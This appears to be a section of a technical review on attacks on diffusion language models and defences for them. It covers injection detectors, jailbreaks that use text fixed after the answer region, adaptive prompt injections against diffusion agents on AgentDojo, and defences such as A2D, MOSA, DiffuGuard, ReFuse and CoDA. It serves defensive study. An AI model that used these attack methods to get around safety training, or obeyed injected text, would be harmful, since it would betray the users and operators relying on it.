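*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) tests a detector on a kind of attack that was missing from its training. The dataset has 5,441 prompts, in which harmless and malicious instructions each appear both inside and after a quoted document. Classifying the instructions by position alone would be right 54.4% of the time, so a detector can't rely on position.

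A DeBERTa detector was right every time when Akhi tested it on a random split of part of the data. Its accuracy fell to 75.5% when the test included three kinds of attack absent from the training data (encoded text, instructions split into parts, and other languages). Labelling every prompt as malicious would have scored 66.0%. In a repeat of this test, every attack the detector missed was one of those three kinds. More training examples of the familiar kinds didn't help, and neither did a larger model.

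Adding just 24 examples of encoded and split attacks to the detector's training data raised its accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5% on a test built around those two kinds of attack. But the detector had learned to flag text for its form rather than its content. The next table shows the percentage of prompts it classified correctly when they were encoded or split in ways that weren't in its training data.

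| Prompt | Before the 24 examples | After |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, encoded | 23.3 | 96.0 |
| Harmless, encoded | 92.0 | 9.3 |
| Malicious, split | 96.0 | 100.0 |
| Harmless, split | 76.7 | 35.3 |

The added examples were all malicious, so they could not teach the detector that encoded text can be harmless. Akhi plans to add harmless examples in the same forms. The dataset is also synthetic. The detector caught only 22.2% of the injections in a small public set written by people, while a detector trained on data from that set caught 98.3%.

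Even a detector with a perfect score on this dataset wouldn't protect the office assistant from the stray line in the minutes. Akhi labels instructions by intent and counts a request from one person to another within a document as harmless. The secretary was asking a colleague for a French translation, so the detector would let the line through as intended, and the answering model would still have to recognise that the request wasn't meant for it.

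## Diffusion models and text placed after the answer

The retrievers, rerankers and detectors in the last section pass their results to a model that writes from left to right. If the office assistant ran on a masked diffusion model instead, its answer would begin as a row of blanks that could have text on both sides, and the text after the blanks can change what the model writes in them. An attacker could therefore influence the answer with text placed after it, which isn't possible with a causal model, though retrieved documents rarely appear there.

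### How a masked diffusion model writes

Training starts from complete texts, as Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, explain. For each text, the training program draws a number λ at random between 0 and 1 and blanks out each token with probability λ. The model predicts the missing tokens from the remaining ones, and training tries to minimise

−(1/λ) Σ log p(xᵢ | x̃)

where the sum runs over the blanked positions, xᵢ is the original token at position i, and x̃ is the text with its blanks. When λ is 0.1, about a tenth of the tokens are missing, and when it is 0.9, most of them are. The model therefore practises every stage between an empty page and a nearly finished one. Dividing by λ stops the texts with many blanks from dominating merely because their sums have more terms.

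To answer a question, the model takes the prompt and adds a fixed number of blanks. It then repeats three operations, which Li, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *DiffuGuard*, set out formally:

1. It predicts a token for every blank at once, using the prompt and whatever it has already filled in.
2. It ranks these predictions, usually by confidence.
3. It keeps the best few and turns the others back into blanks.

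Suppose a resident asks what the new roof will cost. In the first step, the model might keep only "roof" and the final full stop. In the second, it can use both to predict the words between them. The model normally doesn't change tokens it has kept, so an early choice limits all the later ones.

LLaDA mostly fills in the blanks from left to right, although it can fill them in any order. Xie, Song and Luo (2026), in *Where to Start Alignment?*, had it write 128-token answers in 32 steps and recorded where the new tokens appeared. The tokens' average position rose almost linearly from step to step, for harmless and harmful requests alike.

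### Why later text can shape the answer

A causal model gives an answer y to a prompt c the probability

P(y | c) = Π P(yₜ | c, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Text after the answer does not appear in this product. By the earlier proof, it also can't affect the hidden states from which the model predicts the answer. A developer can move that text in front of the answer, as some code-completion tools do, but it then becomes ordinary prompt text.

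A diffusion model with full attention predicts each blank from the prompt, the filled part of the answer and any text s that follows. It learns to do this in training, where the surviving tokens lie on both sides of each gap. Probability theory shows how strong the effect of s should be in a well-trained model:

P(y | c, s) = P(y | c) P(s | c, y) / P(s | c)

An answer becomes more likely if s would be a natural thing to find after it.

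For example, suppose the minutes of a residents' meeting have a gap where the secretary should have recorded whether the roof repair is urgent. From the earlier text alone, a model gives "urgent" a probability of 0.9 and "not urgent" 0.1. The sentence after the gap expresses relief that the work can wait, and such a sentence has a probability of 0.01 after "urgent" and 0.5 after "not urgent". Multiplying gives 0.009 and 0.05, so "not urgent" now has a probability of about 85%. The later sentence has correctly reversed the prediction, and using later text in this way is what makes diffusion models good at filling gaps.

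The same ability can work against safety training. That training makes a model likely to refuse a harmful request, but a refusal may fit badly with the text after the blanks.

### How much fixed text changes the answer

*TrustLDM* (Mo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in four masked diffusion models. The researchers took 50 harmful questions from AdvBench, a standard collection, and placed different kinds of fixed text after the blank answer. GPT-4o judged whether each completed answer was harmful. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over six orders in which the blanks were filled.

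| Model | No added text | Warning | Short misleading text | Longer misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 3 | 36 | 73 | 61 |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 2 | 25 | 72 | 47 |
| LLaDA-MoE | 0 | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| Dream | 0 | 5 | 11 | 27 |

Without added text, no model exceeded 3%, so all four would have passed a conventional safety test. Results were similar on a second set of questions, from JailbreakBench, although Dream's rate with the short misleading text was higher, at 25%.

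The most surprising result came from the warning, which raised LLaDA's rate from 3% to 36% even though it described the damage the harmful act could do. Mo and colleagues conclude that these models are sensitive to later text whether the intent behind it is good or bad. The formula above suggests this may be because a passage about an act's consequences follows more naturally from an answer than from a refusal, but they didn't test that explanation.

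With the short text placed after the answer, LLaDA produced harmful answers eight times as often as LLaDA-MoE. Both are masked diffusion models trained from scratch, so the ability to use later text doesn't by itself determine how far that text overrides safety training. LLaDA-MoE resisted less when the researchers also fixed text before the answer. The short versions then produced harmful answers 59% of the time in LLaDA-MoE and 93% in LLaDA 1.5.

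The longer text did less damage than the short one in LLaDA and LLaDA 1.5. Mo and colleagues found that these models sometimes discussed the added text instead of answering the question, and attributed this to weak instruction-following. A low harmful rate can therefore reflect poor answers rather than caution.

#### Order, blocks and length

When the short text followed the answer, filling the blanks from right to left produced 54% harmful answers on average, compared with 35% to 41% for the other five orders. Right-to-left filling starts with the positions next to the added text, and diffusion models tend to give more weight to text near the blank.

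The filling order had the opposite effect in a privacy test, where the models acted as database managers and received requests for personal information. Right-to-left filling leaked the least, 53% of the time with the short text, compared with 62% to 75% for the other orders. An operator therefore couldn't pick one order that is safest for every purpose. LLaDA-MoE, which had resisted harmful questions well, leaked 77% of the time with the short text and 41% without it.

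Changing the block size from 16 to 128 tokens made little difference. In the original LLaDA, blocks set the order in which the model fills in the answer but don't restrict attention. They do restrict it in LLaDA2.0, which Mo and colleagues didn't test.

Answer length mattered more. With no added text, the rate of harmful answers rose from about 1% at 128 or 256 tokens to about 14% at 1,024. With added text, the rate fell at the longest setting, mostly because the output had become repetitive or meaningless.

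### Who can put text after an answer

These tests assume that someone other than the operator controls text in the answer region. An ordinary chat application doesn't allow this, because it adds the blanks itself after the rest of the prompt.

Agents built on diffusion models follow the same pattern. In *DLLM Agent*, Zhen, Lin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a diffusion model and a left-to-right model on the same records of agents at work and ran them in the same software. Each tool result joined the history, and the diffusion model generated its next action after that history, block by block. An instruction injected into a web page would therefore come before the action in both agents.

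In editing tools, by contrast, text from an untrusted source can reach the position that Mo and colleagues tested. If the secretary asks the assistant to fill a gap in the minutes, the text after the gap may come from a colleague, a contractor or a web page. The same applies to software that completes the middle of a program or the empty cells of a form. An attacker could therefore place an indirect prompt injection after the answer. Nobody appears to have tested this attack. An operator could avoid it by using a model whose mask prevents the answer from attending to the text that follows, but that model would fill gaps less well.

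The TrustLDM results are at most indirect evidence about a retrieved document in its normal place. They show that text that isn't an instruction to a diffusion model can strongly influence its output, but the document would have to influence the answer from before the blanks, as it does in a causal model.

### Safety training at every stage

Researchers have bypassed diffusion models' safety training in several other ways, although some attacks designed for causal models transfer to them poorly. The defences developed in response target harmful content and don't teach a model which source to obey. Xie and colleagues explicitly exclude prompt injection from the threats they address.

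One weakness is that ordinary safety training acts mainly on the beginning of an answer. Jeung and colleagues compared how the safety-trained LLaDA and its base version predicted tokens in the same 150 harmful answers. The predictions differed sharply for the first few tokens and then became much more alike, whether the blanks were filled from left to right, at random or by confidence.

The proposed remedy, A2D, trains the model on harmful answers with random blanks, where the correct prediction for each blank is the end-of-text token. On safe answers, the model has the usual task of restoring the original words. Because the number of blanks varies, the model is trained to stop at any position and any stage of generation. It should therefore decline to complete a harmful answer even if part of it has already appeared.

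The researchers used 30,000 examples to apply A2D to models that had already had safety training. The table gives attack success rates (%) averaged over five kinds of jailbreak, including one designed for diffusion models.

| Model | Original | Refusal training | Preference training | A2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 60.2 | 51.5 | 21.6 | 6.8 |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 58.4 | 49.6 | 48.6 | 9.1 |
| Dream | 40.2 | 36.4 | 22.7 | 2.8 |

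The difference was greatest for the jailbreak designed for diffusion models. It succeeded 82.9% of the time against the original LLaDA, 79.6% against a version with ordinary refusal training, and 1.3% against the A2D version. The A2D version scored less than a point below the original on general and mathematical tests, and higher on coding. A2D models also refused none of the prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

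If the model gives the end-of-text token a high probability at the first blank, the software can also stop before generating anything, which made refusals up to 19.3 times faster.

#### The middle of the answer

Xie and colleagues focus on the middle of the answer instead. They fixed a short phrase at different positions in LLaDA's answers to 100 harmful questions, and the answers became more harmful the later the phrase appeared. The model often returned to a refusal when the phrase was at the very start, but when it was in the middle, the model tended to abandon its refusal so that the answer stayed coherent.

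An attacker who can only write prompts has little control over the middle of the answer. An optimisation method that used the model's internals produced the intended words at the start of the answer in 33% of cases, but around the thirtieth token in only 2%. The researchers attribute this to LLaDA's tendency to generate text from left to right. They conclude that the defender has an advantage in the middle, because training can target any position.

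Their method, MOSA, rewards the model for preferring a refusal somewhere between the 20th and 60th tokens. For each training question, it picks one safe sentence and one harmful sentence and computes

R = maxₖ log P(safe sentence at k) − maxₖ log P(harmful sentence at k)

where k runs over the starting positions in that window. The safe sentence ends with an end-of-text token, so even if the opening goes wrong, the answer stays short. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model protects its other abilities. Training on 3,000 questions took about 12 minutes on two GPUs. Xie and colleagues report substantially lower success rates for eight attack methods, with coding, mathematics and reasoning largely intact.

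The defender's advantage depends on the attacker having access only to the prompt. An attacker who controls text in the answer region, as in the TrustLDM tests, doesn't need to get the model to generate that text.

*Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper, addresses the intermediate steps of generation. If a word agreeing to a harmful request appears during these steps, later steps can build a harmful answer around it, even in a safety-trained model. The paper proposes training the model to produce a safe response from partly filled answers that already contain such words. Unlike A2D, which would end such an answer, this method teaches the model to steer it back to a safe one. The paper reports that the training greatly reduces the weakness with little effect on other tasks, and that it also helps against conventional jailbreaks.

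### Changing how the model fills the blanks

DiffuGuard changes which predictions the model keeps, without changing its weights. Li and colleagues found that LLaDA often assigns high probabilities to both words of refusal and words of agreement in the same step, at different positions. Keeping only the most confident predictions may discard the refusal.

The first part of DiffuGuard therefore adds chance to the ranking. Each prediction gets the score

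(1 − α) × confidence + α × R

where R is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose a word of agreement has a confidence of 0.9, a refusal has 0.7, and the model can keep only one. With α at 0, the refusal always loses. With α at 0.5, it wins about 32% of the time. Randomness also makes the text less fluent, so α starts high and falls steadily to 0 by the last step.

An experiment on timing supports this schedule. Li and colleagues forced the first word of the answer to be "Sorry" at different steps, and forcing it earlier reduced attack success more. This doesn't contradict the finding that the middle matters most, because Li and colleagues varied when a word appeared at a fixed position, while Xie and colleagues varied the position.

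The second part checks each block of the answer. Before generation, the software runs the bare request through the model and stores the average hidden state. If the state for the full prompt differs too much from the stored one, the software treats the request as possibly disguised by the surrounding text. It then blanks out unsafe parts of the answer and has the model fill them in again, with the harmful tokens made less likely.

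Across four models and six kinds of attack, DiffuGuard lowered the average success rate from 47.9% to 14.7%. A later test by other researchers was less favourable.

### Detecting a harmful request before the answer begins

Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) ran that later test in *Beyond the Prompt*. Their own method, ReFuse, uses the hidden states that a diffusion model computes for all the answer positions while they are still blank. Left-to-right models lack these states, which already reflect how the model is interpreting the prompt.

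ReFuse trains two simple classifiers, one on the average state of the prompt and the other on the average state of the blanks. With p₁ and p₂ as their estimates that a request is harmful, the software refuses to answer if

w p₁ + (1 − w) p₂ ≥ τ

where validation data determine the weight w and the threshold τ. Training used 2,048 requests, half of them harmful. The model's weights don't change, and it answers accepted requests in the normal way.

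The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over nine sets of attacks. The safety reminder is an older method that adds a few sentences to the prompt.

| Model | No defence | DiffuGuard | Safety reminder | Prompt classifier alone | ReFuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 63.3 | 46.1 | 28.4 | 11.3 | 3.3 |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 61.1 | 44.7 | 26.6 | 12.3 | 4.0 |
| Dream | 44.3 | 19.7 | 13.9 | 20.3 | 13.2 |

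The blanks helped most against the diffusion-specific jailbreak that A2D also faced. On LLaDA, the jailbreak succeeded 63.4% of the time against the prompt classifier alone, 6.3% against the classifier that used the blanks, and 8.6% against both together. The request was easier to detect from the model's preparation to answer it than from the prompt.

On LLaDA, DiffuGuard only reduced that jailbreak's success rate from 97.1% to 94.3%. The two studies used different attack sets, so neither average is wrong. DiffuGuard's check also needs to separate the underlying request from the surrounding text, and a defender may not always know where that boundary is.

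On Dream, ReFuse barely outperformed the reminder. Attacks that hide a request inside an innocent-looking task still succeeded 87.2% of the time. ReFuse also raised Dream's refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts that resemble harmful ones from 28.3% to 33.3%, while the reminder left that rate almost unchanged. For LLaDA, the rate rose from 12.2% to 15.6%. Refusals of ordinary test questions stayed below 1.5% on average for all three models.

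The classifiers were trained to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so there is no reason to expect them to flag a line asking for a French translation. A detector for prompt injection would need different training data.

### Direct tests of prompt injection

*Only What You've Signed up For* (October 2026) appears to contain the only published test of indirect prompt injection on diffusion agents. It tests DiffusionGemma, LLaDA-2 Mini (the smaller LLaDA2.0 model) and Inception's Mercury 2.5 on the AgentDojo tasks.

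The fixed attacks used the benchmark's own injections. In the adaptive attacks, the attacker could revise an injection after seeing how the agent behaved, with up to 100 attempts per scenario. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, for agents without an added defence.

| Tasks | DiffusionGemma, fixed | DiffusionGemma, adaptive | LLaDA-2 Mini, fixed | LLaDA-2 Mini, adaptive | Mercury 2.5, fixed | Mercury 2.5, adaptive |
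|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 5.3 | 95.2 | 11.4 | 37.0 | 8.8 | 91.4 |
| Workspace | 0.2 | 28.6 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 15.0 |
| Travel | 0.0 | 74.1 | 4.5 | 46.9 | 0.2 | 33.6 |
| Banking | 7.5 | 77.8 | 9.3 | 19.4 | 10.1 | 36.8 |

Diffusion agents are vulnerable. Testing only fixed attacks would have greatly understated the risk, especially for travel, where DiffusionGemma resisted every fixed attack but failed in 74% of scenarios against attackers who adapted.

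Adaptive attacks succeeded less often against LLaDA-2 Mini, probably in part because it is a weak agent. Under fixed attacks, it completed between 15% and 35% of users' tasks, compared with 58% to 68% for DiffusionGemma and 70% to 83% for Mercury. An agent that often fails to carry out the user's requests will also fail to carry out some of the attacker's. Zhen and colleagues likewise found that their diffusion agent produced malformed tool calls more often than its left-to-right counterpart.

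The test can't show whether diffusion makes injection easier or harder, because it has no causal model for comparison. The AgentDojo results for Gemma-4-12B in the sandwiching experiments can't serve as that comparison, because they come from a smaller model in a different study. Testing DiffusionGemma and its Gemma 4 parent against the same attackers would give a much better comparison.

The study also does not test injections in a prompt with full attention. DiffusionGemma reads its prompt causally, LLaDA-2 Mini lets later text affect earlier text only within a block, and Mercury's attention mask is unknown. The original LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5 and Dream have the system prompts most exposed to later text, but the researchers ran them only on Slack tasks without attacks, to find out which models could work as agents. DiffusionGemma did best, and they kept LLaDA-2 Mini as an example of masked diffusion.

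#### Restricting actions during generation

The same researchers propose a defence called CoDA, which doesn't require the model to recognise an injection. Before the agent reads any tool output, a policy lists the tools the agent may use for the user's task and, where possible, the permitted recipients, web addresses and other sensitive values. At each generation step, CoDA finds the parts of the draft that name a tool or a sensitive value and blocks tokens that would break the policy.

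CoDA has to check complete values rather than single tokens. If the permitted recipients are Alice and Bob, and the model splits their names into "Al-ice" and "B-ob", checking each position separately would also allow "Al-ob". CoDA stores the permitted names as a tree of token sequences, so only whole names pass. If a correction makes other parts of the tool call wrong, the software reopens those parts and lets the model fill them again.

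With policies that people had checked and revised, no adaptive attack succeeded against DiffusionGemma or LLaDA-2 Mini on any of the four sets of tasks. The next table shows the percentage of users' tasks that DiffusionGemma completed under adaptive attack.

| Tasks | No policy | Policy at every step | Policy at the last step only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 62.9 | 66.7 | 35.5 |
| Workspace | 50.0 | 51.7 | 42.9 |
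| Travel | 25.2 | 68.8 | 60.0 |
| Banking | 54.2 | 44.4 | 0.0 |

Applying the policy only at the end also stopped nearly all attacks, but it made the agent much less useful. When the software enforces the policy from the beginning, the model can adjust the rest of its action to fit. Software can also restrict a left-to-right model's next token, but the model can't change what it has already written without starting again from that point.

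The perfect security score depends on the policies. The researchers refined the checked policies during development and treat them as an upper bound. When GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash or Claude Opus 5 wrote the policies from the user's request alone, DiffusionGemma still resisted every attack on three sets of tasks but failed in 9% to 12.5% of banking scenarios. A separate guard that prompted a language model let through at most 6.3% of adaptive attacks and preserved more banking tasks than the checked policies.

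CoDA fixes its policy outside the model before any untrusted text arrives, so a document can't alter the policy, whatever attention mask the model uses. But CoDA controls actions much better than wording. It could stop the office assistant from emailing the minutes to a stranger, but it wouldn't block a summary in French, because that would break no rule about tools or recipients.
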